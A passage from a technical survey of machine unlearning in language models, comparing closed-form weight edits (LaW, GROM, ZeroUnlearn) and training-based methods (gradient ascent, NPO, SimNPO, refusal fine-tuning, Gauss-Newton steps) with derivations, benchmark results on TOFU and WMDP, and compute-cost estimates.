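Before changing each layer, LaW also tests which facts the model still gives and computes the update only for those. Without this step, GPT-2 XL kept 13.5% of its CounterFact facts instead of 10.9%, and 24.0% of its Wiki-Latest facts instead of 19.3%. The step slightly lowered accuracy on most of the general tasks. It may also leave some facts only partly deleted, which this comparison doesn't measure. LaW stops targeting a fact in the remaining layers as soon as the model fails on one wording, even if the right answer is still a close second.

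The starting point matters far more than either of these settings. With the limit $\beta$ set to 0.2, LaW left 0.1% of the zsRE facts and 12.6% of the CounterFact facts when it started from MEMIT's update, but 88% and 92% when it started from small random numbers. MEMIT's update alone leaves about 5% and 19%, so it deletes most of the facts before the optimization begins.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the optimizer gets stuck in a local optimum when it starts from random numbers. The form of the problem suggests a different explanation, which they don't discuss. Let $x$ be one row of $\Delta$, written as a column vector. The row adds $x^TK_eK_e^Tx$ to the disturbance of the forget keys and uses up $x^TKK^Tx$ of the budget. The best return on the budget comes from the vector with the largest $\mu$ in

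$$K_eK_e^T\,x = \mu\,KK^T\,x,$$

which is a *generalized eigenvalue problem*. The exact optimum sets every row of $\Delta$ to a multiple of this one vector, because any budget spent elsewhere earns less.

For example, suppose two directions each have an old weight of 100, with 900 forget keys on the first and 800 on the second. A unit of budget produces 9 units of disturbance on the first direction and 8 on the second. The exact solution therefore uses the whole budget on the first direction and leaves the 800 facts on the second untouched. With thousands of facts on thousands of directions, the exact solution would delete them very poorly.

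A problem of this kind also has no inferior local optima where an optimizer could get stuck, so if left to run, the optimizer would move towards the single best direction. LaW probably works because it starts from MEMIT's update, which is already spread over many directions, and stops before the optimization concentrates the update in one. The objective gives $\Delta$ and $-\Delta$ the same score, although one may weaken an answer and the other strengthen it, so the starting point also determines the sign of the change.

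This would explain the failure from a random start, but so would an optimizer that ran for too few steps. Someone with the code could tell the two apart by checking the singular values of the final $\Delta$, since a single dominant value would confirm the concentration. Until then, it seems wise to tune the number of optimization steps and not assume that more steps delete more.

### GROM: keys from every token

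GROM needs no triples, because Batorski and colleagues take a key at every position where the model should no longer predict the next token. In a question-answer pair, those are the positions that predict the answer's tokens, and in a novel they are all the positions. GROM runs the forget set and the retain set through the model once for each layer it edits, collects $s$ forget keys in $K_e$ and $r$ retain keys in $K_r$, and solves

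$$\min_\Delta\ \frac{w_r}{r}\|\Delta K_r\|^2 + \frac{w_f}{s}\|\Delta K_e - D\|^2 + \mu\|\Delta\|^2.$$

This is *ridge regression*, meaning least squares with a penalty on the size of the solution. The weight $w_r$ keeps outputs for the retain set in place, $w_f$ moves the outputs for the forget set by the amounts in $D$, and $\mu$ keeps the update small. The solution is

$$\Delta = \frac{w_f}{s}\,DK_e^T\left(\frac{w_r}{r}K_rK_r^T + \frac{w_f}{s}K_eK_e^T + \mu I\right)^{-1}.$$

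It has the same shape as MEMIT's formula, with $D$ in place of the residual and the operator's own retain set in place of a general text sample. But $D$ requires no search. For a position that predicts "Toorak", GROM uses

$$d = -b\,\alpha\,u,$$

where $u$ is the direction that most increases the model's score for "Toorak", $b$ is the edit strength, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. The direction $u$ comes straight from the matrix that turns the final vector into token scores. GROM therefore takes no gradient steps at any stage, and the label "closed-form" fits the whole procedure.

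The factor $\alpha$ stops GROM from suppressing ordinary words. It equals one minus the ratio of a token's frequency in the retain set to its frequency in the forget set, or zero if that is negative. If "Toorak" makes up 0.2% of the forget tokens and 0.05% of the retain tokens, $\alpha$ is 0.75. It is close to zero for "the", which is about equally common in both sets. Suppressing words has little effect on multiple-choice tests such as WMDP, where the answer is only a letter. For these tests, Batorski and colleagues instead push every forget output in one fixed random direction, which garbles the model's internal representation of the topic.

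A longer list of facts affects GROM differently from MEMIT because GROM divides each term by the number of keys. MEMIT's $\lambda$ is fixed, so a direction common to many facts loses more of its output with every fact the operator adds. The corresponding weight in GROM, $s\,w_r/w_f$, grows with the list. Doubling a list of similar facts keeps the removed share of a common direction about the same, but it weakens the deletion of any fact whose key has a direction that no other key shares. The operator can compensate by raising $b$, but this does more damage elsewhere. Batorski and colleagues also sample the keys down to a fixed number, so some tokens in a long text contribute no key, and their deletion depends on similar tokens that do.

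GROM edits a few neighbouring late layers. To choose them, it measures how much each MLP layer directly raises the scores of the forget tokens, subtracts the same measure for the retain tokens, and takes the group of layers with the highest average. Meng and colleagues found that editing late layers worked poorly, but their method changes the vector at the subject, so later layers must still carry that change to the end of the prompt. GROM instead changes the vector at the position where the model predicts the answer. This may suppress particular words while earlier layers still carry the fact.

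An explicit formula also makes it possible to calculate what any one example contributed to the update. Batorski and colleagues show how to find the difference between the update with and without an example by solving a small system whose size is the number of tokens in that example, without inverting the large matrix again. They propose this for auditing individual deletion requests. The result is exact for one layer with its keys held fixed, but when GROM edits several layers, removing an example would also change the keys in the later ones. Measuring an example's contribution to the edit also doesn't establish that the model has lost the fact.

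### ZeroUnlearn: blocking the old values

AlphaEdit restricts which keys an update can respond to. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroUnlearn*, restrict what the matrix can return. They collect the values that it currently gives for the forget keys and construct a projector $P$ that strips any output of its components along those values. They then replace $W_0$ with $MW_0$, where $M$ includes this projector, and choose the rest of $M$ by least squares. The forget keys should lead to a neutral value, such as the one for an end-of-text token, and the outputs for 100,000 ordinary Wikipedia entries should change as little as possible. The solution is

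$$M = P(A + W_0)W_0^T\left[W_0(B + I)W_0^T\right]^{-1},$$

with $A = V_eK_e^T + VK^T$ and $B = K_eK_e^T + KK^T$. As before, $K_e$ and $V_e$ hold the forget keys and their new values, while $K$ and $V$ hold the keys and current outputs for the ordinary entries.

The new output for a forget key is exactly perpendicular to all the old forget values, which MEMIT doesn't guarantee. But multiplying by $M$ affects all of the matrix's outputs, including those for unrelated text. In Llama 3.2 3B, one of the models Lin and colleagues tested, a value has 3,072 entries. Fifty facts block at most 50 of 3,072 output directions, or 1.6%. A thousand facts can block a third of them, and 3,072 facts with independent values would leave the layer with no output. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend this version only for small forget sets, and their main tests of it used 50 facts.

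For longer lists they return to adding an update. They use AlphaEdit's projector to protect ordinary keys and replace the hard block on old values with a penalty for resembling them. The penalty multiplies $\Delta$ from the left and the forget keys multiply it from the right, so no single inverse isolates $\Delta$ as it does in MEMIT. The condition for the minimum has the form

$$Q\Delta H + \Delta C = Z,$$

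which is a *Sylvester equation*. Lin and colleagues solve it on paper by writing all the entries of $\Delta$ as one long vector. A $d \times d$ matrix has $d^2$ entries, so this gives $d^2$ equations in $d^2$ unknowns. Inverting a system of $n$ equations takes about $n^3$ operations, which here makes $d^6$. With $d = 1{,}000$, that is $10^{18}$ operations on a matrix of $10^{12}$ numbers, or about four terabytes at four bytes per number. They judge this infeasible and use gradient descent in a variant that they call ZeroUnlearn-GD. The problem is convex, meaning that it has no inferior local minima, so the descent should reach the same answer if it runs long enough.

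The equation can be solved in order $d^3$ operations, the same as for the inverse in MEMIT, instead of the order $d^6$ that this method needs. $Q$, $H$ and $C$ are symmetric, and $H$ and $C$ share a set of perpendicular directions because they contain the same projector. A change of coordinates therefore splits the equation into $d^2$ separate equations with one unknown each. An exact solution for long lists looks feasible, so ZeroUnlearn-GD seems to be convenient rather than necessary.

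When Lin and colleagues ran causal tracing on the two Llama models, the subject appeared to matter most in the bottom layers. Editing those layers badly damaged the models' general abilities, so they edited the middle layers instead.

### Protecting the nearest neighbours

AlphaEdit and ZeroUnlearn protect keys from general text, which may have little in common with the facts closest to the forget set. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, proposed protecting the closest harmless material directly. The intended use is hazardous knowledge, where a question about patching a software flaw resembles one about exploiting it. The closed-form version of the method computes

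$$W = W_0 - W_0P_fP_\perp.$$

$P_f$ selects the main directions of the hazardous questions, and $P_\perp$ removes the main directions of matched harmless ones. The update cancels what the matrix returns for the hazardous directions, except where they overlap with the harmless ones. It requires no target answer and no training. Ronchetti applies it to the output matrices of the attention layers in the last quarter of the network, partly because the corresponding statistics for MLP layers take 16 to 25 times as much memory.

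In these tests, the directions that carry 95% of the variation in the harmless questions took up 8% of the dimensions on average, so the deletion had enough room in the other 92%. Yet accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 41.1% to 39.1% in Gemma 3 4B and from 38.4% to 31.5% in Granite 4.2 3B, both still above the roughly 25% expected from guessing. A likely reason is that much of the hazardous knowledge uses the same directions as the harmless knowledge, so protecting the harmless knowledge also preserves the hazardous knowledge. The same could happen with a list of facts if an operator protected the keys of neighbourhood prompts, since other people's places of residence may depend on many of the same directions as James Gobbo's.

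## How to delete by training

Training needs no keys or target values. Instead, the operator chooses a *loss*, a number that is lower the closer the model comes to the desired behaviour. The *gradient* of the loss is its slope with respect to every weight. Each training step moves all the weights $\theta$ a short way downhill:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. The methods below differ mainly in the loss $L$. They all use $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. This is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

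### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Gradient ascent raises it on the forget set, which is the same as minimising

$$L_{GA} = \mathbb{E}_F[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_F$ is the average over the forget set. The prediction loss has no upper bound, because the logarithm of a probability falls to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. Lowering an answer's probability from one in a million to one in a trillion improves $L_{GA}$ by about 14, although no user would notice the difference.

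An answer of one token, such as "Toorak", shows what a step does. Let $p$ be its probability and $p_k$ the probability of some other token $k$. If a step acted directly on the scores that go into the softmax, it would change them by

$$\Delta z_{\text{Toorak}} = -\eta(1-p), \qquad \Delta z_k = +\eta\,p_k.$$

The push on "Toorak" is only $0.01\eta$ when $p = 0.99$, but $0.999\eta$ when $p = 0.001$. It is therefore weakest while the model gives the fact a high probability, and strongest once the fact is gone. In ordinary training, the same factor, $1-p$, makes the push fade as the model learns the answer. In gradient ascent it does not fade, and because real steps act on shared weights, each further push also changes the answers to other prompts.

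*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) measured the damage on TOFU's invented authors. The researchers scored deletion by *forget quality*, the p-value of a statistical test comparing the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set. A value near 1 means the test finds no difference, and they counted anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. When they deleted 5% of the authors (200 questions), utility quickly fell to zero and the model produced gibberish. When they deleted 1% (40 questions), forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step and then dropped sharply. An operator could stop at the peak, but the researchers found no pattern that predicts when it comes. Finding it also requires a retrained model, which an operator doesn't have in a real deletion.

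Other models have the same problem. Shankar and colleagues describe a run on a 2.7-billion-parameter model in which perplexity reached about $10^{71}$, and a proof that gradient ascent drives the values inside MLP layers towards infinity. One remedy limits the size of the weight change by passing it through a sine function. This kept training stable in a 70-billion-parameter model, where the usual version diverged.

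Another weakness is that other tokens gain in proportion to the probability they already have, as the formula for $\Delta z_k$ shows. Much of the probability that "the United Kingdom" loses may therefore go to "Britain". Shankar and colleagues call this the *squeezing effect*, and it applies to any method that only lowers the probability of a particular answer. They also cite a proof that gradient ascent can raise the loss on the forget set while leaving the internal representations largely intact. Gradient ascent does not reverse learning, although early work often justified it on that basis.

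### What the retain set can protect

Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set, with a weight $\lambda$:

$$L_{GD} = L_{GA} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_R[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)].$$

Another option is to penalise the *KL divergence* on the retain set, which measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of the original model. While the retain loss trains the model on one correct answer per question, the KL penalty preserves the original model's probabilities for all tokens, including its mistakes.

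Neither the KL penalty nor the retain loss does much at first. The KL divergence starts at its minimum, where its slope is zero, and a model that already answers the retain set well can barely improve on it. The first steps are therefore almost pure gradient ascent, and both terms can only repair damage after it appears. This may be why the KL penalty made so little difference in the TOFU tests that McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) report in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*. After 5% of TOFU's fictitious authors were deleted from Llama 2 7B, utility was 0.43 with the penalty and 0.44 without it, compared with 0.60 for a retrained model.

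Adding a retain term doesn't give the loss a minimum either. The combined loss can keep falling as long as the weights can move in some direction that makes the forget set less likely without harming performance on the retain set. Meanwhile, abilities that no retain example tests can deteriorate.

The results of Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, show how much protection a retain set gives in practice. They also deleted 5% of the TOFU authors from Llama 2 7B:

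| ROUGE score on | Original model | Gradient ascent | Gradient difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained invented authors | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Real authors | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| World facts | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

The retain set prevented total collapse, but the model still lost more than half its score on the retained authors, even though their questions were in the retain set. The retained authors resemble the deleted authors more than the world facts do, so they presumably share more of the weights that gradient ascent changes.

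On TOFU, the retain set can include every other author from the fine-tuning data. For knowledge from pretraining, it can only be a tiny sample of what the model knows, so it makes sense to fill part of it with facts that closely resemble those in the forget set. If the operator is deleting James Gobbo's place of residence, for example, the retain set could include other people's places of residence.

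The two gradients can also differ greatly in length, in which case the longer one dominates the step. A variant called normalized gradient difference divides each gradient by its length before combining them. Shankar and colleagues report that it gave 40% higher utility on TOFU than standard gradient difference, with comparable forgetting.

### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues derived NPO from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. NPO treats each answer in the forget set as rejected and uses no preferred answer. With $\pi_0$ for the original model, the loss is

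$$L_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_F\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

The number $\beta$ is the method's temperature (strictly, an inverse temperature). To find the gradient, write $r = (\pi_\theta/\pi_0)^\beta$ for one answer. Since $\log r = \beta(\log\pi_\theta - \log\pi_0)$ and $\pi_0$ is fixed, $\nabla r = \beta r\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. The chain rule then gives

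$$\nabla\left[\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1+r)\right] = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\beta r\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta}{1+r} = \frac{2r}{1+r}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta.$$

This is the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by $2r/(1+r)$. At the start $r = 1$, so the factor is 1 and NPO behaves exactly like gradient ascent. The factor then shrinks as the answer becomes less likely than it was. The table shows it for the three values of $\beta$ that Dorna and colleagues tried when tuning NPO:

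| Fall in the answer's probability | $\beta = 0.05$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 times | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| 1 million times | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.002 |
| 10 billion times | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.00002 |

The probability is for the whole answer, so a ten-token answer becomes 10 billion times less likely when each token becomes only ten times less likely. A one-token answer that has dropped from 0.9 to 0.009 is already deleted for most purposes, but with $\beta = 0.1$ NPO still pushes it down at 77% of full strength. The operator therefore probably needs a higher $\beta$ for a list of triples with short answers than for one with long answers. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent.

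Zhang and colleagues proved how fast each method moves away from the original model in a much simpler setting, logistic regression with a few nearly unrelated examples. With gradient ascent, the distance grows in proportion to the number of steps $t$. With NPO, it grows only with the logarithm of $t$. A rough version of the argument uses $u$, the amount by which an answer's log-probability has fallen. Once $u$ is large, the factor is about $2e^{-\beta u}$, so $u$ grows at a rate proportional to $e^{-\beta u}$, and the solution is

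$$u \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\log t + \text{constant}.$$

NPO slows down but never stops completely. With $\beta = 0.1$, reducing the log-probability by another 10 multiplies the total number of steps by about 2.7.

The proof assumes plain gradient descent, whereas Zhang and colleagues' TOFU experiments used AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. If all the gradients halve, the steps soon return to nearly their old length. NPO's factor still reduces the influence of facts the model has lost relative to facts it still gives, and of the forget set relative to the retain set, but with AdamW it can't slow the whole run as it does in the proof. A retain term should therefore matter more than the theory suggests, and Zhang and colleagues found that it became more important as the forget set grew.

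NPO's results on larger forget sets were a clear advance in 2024. On Llama 2 7B, several methods passed the 0.05 threshold for forget quality when deleting 1% of the authors, though with only 40 questions the test has little power to detect a difference. At 5%, only NPO and its variants passed. At 10%, only NPO with a retain loss passed while keeping most of the model's utility, and at 20% and 30% it was the only method to pass at all. At 50%, its forget quality was about 0.001 with the standard settings. Raising the retain weight to 5 for 50% of the authors, and to 12 for 90%, brought forget quality above 0.05 and utility above 0.55.

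Deleting 90% of TOFU means deleting the answers to 3,600 questions about 180 invented people. The model learned them all in one round of fine-tuning, so the test is weak evidence about deleting thousands of unrelated facts learned in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues also compared the methods on the 1%, 5% and 10% tasks, using the epoch where each method had its best forget quality. Finding that epoch again requires a retrained model.

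In the same experiments, a retain weight of up to 2 improved both forget quality and utility, but a weight of 5 reduced forget quality. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves the usual form of an answer while NPO removes its content. The model then gives a fluent wrong answer, much as a retrained model would.

### SimNPO and what followed

NPO measures forgetting relative to the original model. If that model gave one answer a probability of 0.9 and another 0.001, NPO pushes both down by the same ratio, although the second is already very unlikely. Fan and colleagues call this *reference model bias*. In their 5% TOFU test, NPO had a forget quality of 0.81 on the half of the questions with longer answers and 0.58 on the half with shorter ones. Forget quality was close to zero on the facts the model had memorised most strongly.

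Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the original model from the loss and uses the average log-probability per token:

$$L_{SimNPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_F\left[\log\left(1 + \pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta/|y|}\right)\right],$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. (The full version has a margin parameter, which Fan and colleagues normally set to zero.) With $s = \pi_\theta^{\beta/|y|}$, the factor on the gradient becomes

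$$\frac{2s}{1+s}\cdot\frac{1}{|y|}.$$

The difference is large for short answers. Suppose the probability of a one-token answer falls from 0.9 to 0.1. NPO with $\beta = 0.1$ still pushes at 89% of its starting strength. For SimNPO with $\beta = 2.5$, a setting that McKinney and colleagues used, the factor falls from 0.87 to 0.006. SimNPO has then almost stopped pushing the probability down, though "Toorak" may still be the model's most likely answer.

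Reported results for SimNPO vary between studies. Fan and colleagues measured a forget quality of 0.99 on the 5% task, compared with 0.79 for NPO, with similar utility (0.58 and 0.57). With default settings, McKinney and colleagues got a forget quality of 0.63 on the 5% task but only 0.02 on the 10% task, below the threshold for meaningful forgetting. Dorna and colleagues found no loss of utility, but *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a stark loss even with a retain term, and attributes it to the lack of any term that ties the model to the original.

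In Dorna and colleagues' ranking of eight unlearning methods, SimNPO came first when the score included privacy and sixth when it counted only forgetting and utility. Its forgetting score was 0.32, almost the same as the 0.31 of a model never trained on the facts, while gradient difference scored 0.97. These results suggest that SimNPO is suited to imitating a retrained model. An operator who wants to make an answer as unlikely as possible needs a method that lowers its probability further.

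Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, avoid gradient ascent altogether. They first train the model to know the forget set even better, with a KL penalty on the retain set, which gives weights $\theta_{mem}$. They then move the original weights $\theta_0$ the opposite way:

$$\theta_{new} = \theta_0 + \alpha(\theta_0 - \theta_{mem}).$$

The training can't run away, because the loss it minimises has a lower bound. The operator sets the length of the final move with $\alpha$ and can try several values without retraining. With very little training, the method is the same as a gradient ascent step from the original model, so it changes the stability of ascent more than its direction.

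On TOFU with Llama 2 7B, the best version kept utility intact and reached a forget quality of 0.068, the highest in the comparison but only just above the threshold. Huang and colleagues report a forget quality of 0.007 for NPO, far below the 0.79 that Fan and colleagues measured. Even plain gradient ascent left utility at 0.63 in Huang and colleagues' runs, while it reduced utility to zero in Fan and colleagues'. The two papers differed in how aggressively they trained the model to forget, so differences in forget quality between them are weak evidence about the methods.

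### Refusal fine-tuning

The ordinary version of refusal fine-tuning replaces each answer in the forget set with a refusal and trains as usual, with a retain term:

$$L_{IDK} = \mathbb{E}_F[-\log\pi_\theta(\text{"I don't know"}\mid x)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_R[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)].$$

This loss has a lower bound, so training can't diverge as gradient ascent does. But the loss doesn't include the correct answer. A step raises the probability of "I" as the first word of the reply, and "Toorak" becomes less likely only because probabilities must sum to one. Once the model almost always begins with "I", the gradient is close to zero and further training barely changes the weights. The model also hasn't been trained on what should follow "He lived in", because every reply in the forget set was a refusal. A prompt that supplies those words may bypass the refusal and lead the model to state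 the fact.

Dorna and colleagues' results fit this account. The ordinary version had a forgetting score of 0.08, the lowest of the eight methods, and kept 93% of the original utility. The score is based on how well the model can still predict the correct answers, and by that measure most of the knowledge was intact.

The preference version uses DPO, with the refusal as the preferred answer and the true answer as the rejected one:

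$$L_{DPO} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_F\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{refusal})}{\pi_0(\text{refusal})} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{answer})}{\pi_0(\text{answer})}\right)\right].$$

Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Each step now makes the refusal more likely and the true answer less likely, whereas NPO only makes the true answer less likely. In Dorna and colleagues' tests, the preference version scored 0.56 on forgetting, close to NPO's 0.52.

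However, the model can also reduce this loss by learning only the refusal. Suppose the original model gives the refusal a probability of one in a billion, and training raises it to nearly 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, this cuts the push on both answers to about 22% of its starting value, even if the true answer is as likely as before. The preference version is thus more likely to remove a fact than ordinary refusal training, but a model that reliably refuses may still contain it.

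Refusals can also spread to questions that the model should answer. Every example in the forget set has the same reply, so the parts of the gradient tied to particular names vary between examples, while the part tied to being asked a question adds up. The model therefore learns most easily to say "I don't know" to questions in general. Zhang and colleagues saw both versions refuse commonsense questions.

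Fan and colleagues' figures for ordinary refusal training show the same thing on the retained authors. The ROUGE score of the model's replies dropped from 0.98 to 0.55, but the probability of the correct answers only from 0.99 to 0.86. Under NPO both fell by about half, to 0.47 and 0.51. The refusal-trained model apparently still had much of the knowledge but didn't use it in its replies. To limit the spread of refusals, the retain set should contain questions in the same form as the forget set, with real answers, because general text won't teach the model when to answer a question about a person.

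A variant called AltPO replaces the refusal with plausible false answers that the model generates. In Dorna and colleagues' tests, it had a forgetting score of 0.63 and the same utility as the preference version. Because the replies vary, there is no single phrase to spread to other answers. For a privacy request about a real person, however, AltPO trains the model to make false statements about that person.

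### Gauss-Newton steps

A retain loss corrects damage after it has happened. McKinney and colleagues instead calculate in advance how a weight change will affect the retain set. For a small change $\delta$, the KL divergence on the retain set is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^TG\,\delta.$$

$G$ is the *Gauss-Newton matrix*, which records how sensitive the model's outputs are to each combination of weights. If $g$ is the gradient of the prediction loss on the forget set, the change that raises this loss the most for a given amount of KL divergence is

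$$\delta \propto G^{-1}g.$$

Plain gradient ascent changes the weights along $g$. Multiplying $g$ by $G^{-1}$ makes the change smaller in directions the retain set is sensitive to and larger in the others.

$G$ has a row and a column for every weight, so no one can store it for a large model. McKinney and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC, which treats each weight matrix separately and replaces its part of $G$ with two much smaller matrices. For an MLP output matrix, one is $A = \mathbb{E}[kk^T]$, averaged over keys from the retain set. The other, $B$, is the corresponding average for the gradients at the matrix's outputs. Let $K_e$ hold the keys from the forget set, and let $J$ hold the slopes of the forget-set loss with respect to the outputs for those keys. The update is then

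$$\Delta \propto B^{-1}JK_e^TA^{-1}.$$

The right-hand side of the Gauss-Newton step closely resembles MEMIT's formula, $\Delta = RK_e^T(KK^T + K_eK_e^T)^{-1}$, because $A$ is the same kind of covariance that MEMIT estimates from Wikipedia. The Gauss-Newton step replaces MEMIT's residual $R$, which requires a search for each fact, with a gradient from a single backward pass. The extra factor $B^{-1}$ also protects output directions that the rest of the network is sensitive to.

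The Gauss-Newton method also resembles knowledge washing, but its objective is linear in the weight change instead of quadratic. Its solution therefore has a definite sign and covers the directions of many forget keys, whereas the exact optimum of knowledge washing concentrates on a single direction.

The step has no target. The matrix that MEMIT inverts includes the forget keys, so the change levels off as the output approaches the new value. McKinney and colleagues leave the forget set out of $G$ because including it generally caused more damage elsewhere, so the operator has to set the size of the change. They scale each step to cause about the same KL divergence on the retain set, whatever the forget set contains, so a longer list of facts has to be deleted within the same limit on divergence. The operator can take a larger step, which makes the approximation less accurate, or take several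 steps and recompute $G$ each time.

On TOFU one step was enough. These are McKinney and colleagues' results for Llama 2 7B:

| | Forget quality, 5% | Utility, 5% | Forget quality, 10% | Utility, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Gradient difference | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.0003 | 0.07 |
| SimNPO | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Gauss-Newton, one step | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.57 |

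The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because McKinney and colleagues tried a range of step sizes for it but ran SimNPO with default settings. The gap at 10% is still large. The new method's model was less fluent than SimNPO's on the forget set, and it answered one question about an author's genre with a string of garbled names.

To remove hazardous knowledge, they trained layers 3 to 6 of Zephyr 7B, a chat model, for eight steps. Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 64.3% to 30.1%, while accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell only from 58.4% to 57.2%. The KL divergence from the original model on 30,000 ordinary instructions was about 45% lower than with RMU, a method that trains the model to scramble its internal vectors for the forget texts.

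The quality of the approximation to $G$ matters a great deal. A version that takes less computation keeps only the diagonal, which treats every weight as independent of the others. In tests on a smaller model, this version could also reach high forget quality, but with much more damage. MEMIT uses a full covariance matrix of keys for the same reason, since protecting each entry of a key separately would miss the combinations of entries that occur in ordinary text.

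A single Gauss-Newton step closely resembles a solved update. The operator collects statistics on ordinary text, computes one gradient, solves a linear system and adds the result to the weights. Like GROM, the method accepts plain text. The step is still a local approximation to a nonlinear network, so the operator has to test whether it removed the facts.

### Spectral updates

In *Spectral Unlearning*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) change the optimizer but not the loss. They point out that AdamW, without its running averages, moves every weight by the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient, and so does not account for how the entries of a weight matrix work together.

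Their update starts from the singular value decomposition of a matrix's gradient, $U\Sigma V^T$, which splits it into pairs of input and output directions with a strength for each pair. It then sets all the strengths to 1:

$$\Delta W = -\eta\,UV^T.$$

A direction that many forget examples share no longer dominates the step. The step also changes the matrix's output for any input by at most $\eta$ times the input's length, even if the input is unlike anything in the retain set. These changes can still add up over many steps. Computing the decomposition at every step would be too slow, so Choi and colleagues used existing optimizers that approximate it, of which SOAP worked best.

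Each model's score is a harmonic mean of forgetting, privacy and utility. On the 5% TOFU task with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, NPO scored 0.54 with AdamW and 0.67 with SOAP, compared with 0.72 for a retrained model. On the 10% task, it scored 0.69 with both optimizers. With Sophia, which like AdamW treats weights one at a time, NPO scored 0.66 on the 5% task and 0.68 on the 10% task, so most of the gain on the 5% task came from replacing AdamW. Gradient difference gained more in one case, the 10% task with a three-billion-parameter model, where it scored 0.38 with AdamW, 0.58 with Sophia and 0.61 with SOAP.

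Spectral updates resemble the solved updates much less than Gauss-Newton steps do. They limit how much one step can affect any input, but they use no statistics on ordinary keys, so they protect common keys no more than rare ones. The retain loss still has to provide that protection.

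## Estimating the compute cost

Most of the compute in a deletion goes to running text through the model. A forward pass uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with $N$ weights needs about $2N$ operations per token. The backward pass takes about $4N$ more, half to carry the gradient back through the layers and half to compute the gradient for each weight. Training therefore takes about $6N$ operations per token. These counts leave out the operations that compare tokens in attention, which add little for short prompts.

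### Formulas for training and for MEMIT

Training for $E$ epochs costs about

$$C_{train} \approx 6N\,E\,(T_f + T_r),$$

where $T_f$ and $T_r$ are the numbers of forget and retain tokens in one epoch. Gradient ascent has no retain tokens. NPO also needs each answer's probability under the original model, which adds $2NT_f$ per epoch, or $2NT_f$ once if the operator stores the probabilities.

MEMIT's cost has three main parts:

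$$C_{MEMIT} \approx \underbrace{T_c\,(2N + 2Lq^2)}_{\text{covariance}} + \underbrace{4N\,n\,S\,c\,t}_{\text{value search}} + \underbrace{L\,(2q^3 + 2nq^2)}_{\text{solves}}.$$

The operator computes the covariance of ordinary keys once per model, from a text sample of $T_c$ tokens. $L$ is the number of edited layers, and $q$ is the length of a key. The value search runs $S$ steps for each of $n$ facts, on $c$ copies of a $t$-token prompt. It takes $4N$ operations per token instead of $6N$ because the weights are frozen and need no gradients. The last term covers one matrix solve per edited layer.

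For GPT-J, $N$ is 6 billion, $L$ is 6, $q$ is 16,384 and $S$ is 25. The table gives the cost of 10,000 facts, assuming five copies of 15 tokens per prompt and 500 tokens per text sample. Meng and colleagues measured the times on A6000 graphics processors when they inserted 10,000 facts. Deletion needs the same steps with a different target.

| Work | Operations | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance from 100,000 samples | $8\times10^{17}$ | Not reported |
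| Value search | $4.5\times10^{17}$ | 6.54 hours |
| Rerunning the prompts for each layer | $5\times10^{16}$ | 0.90 hours, including the solves |
| Six matrix solves | $9\times10^{13}$ | (in the row above) |
| *One epoch of gradient ascent, for comparison* | $5\times10^{15}$ | |

The six solves need about as much arithmetic as the value search for two facts, so they add very little computation. Nearly all the work that grows with the number of facts is gradient descent.

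Meng and colleagues nevertheless say the matrix inversion was the slowest step in the remaining 0.90 hours. Either the inversion ran far below the processor's normal speed, or rerunning the prompts took more of the time than they suggest. This matters for longer lists because rerunning the prompts takes longer with more facts, while the inversion takes the same time.

### When the value search costs more than an epoch of training

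Suppose each fact corresponds to $f$ tokens of training text. Dividing the cost of the value search by the cost of one epoch of gradient ascent gives

$$\frac{4N\,n\,S\,c\,t}{6N\,n\,f} = \frac{2\,S\,c\,t}{3f}.$$

The model size and the number of facts cancel, so a longer list doesn't change the comparison. The search costs more whenever $f$ is below $\tfrac{2}{3}Sct$. With 25 steps, a single copy of each prompt and training sentences of the same length, it costs as much as 17 epochs. With five copies it costs as much as 83. (The true figures are somewhat lower, since the backward pass can stop at the highest edited layer.)

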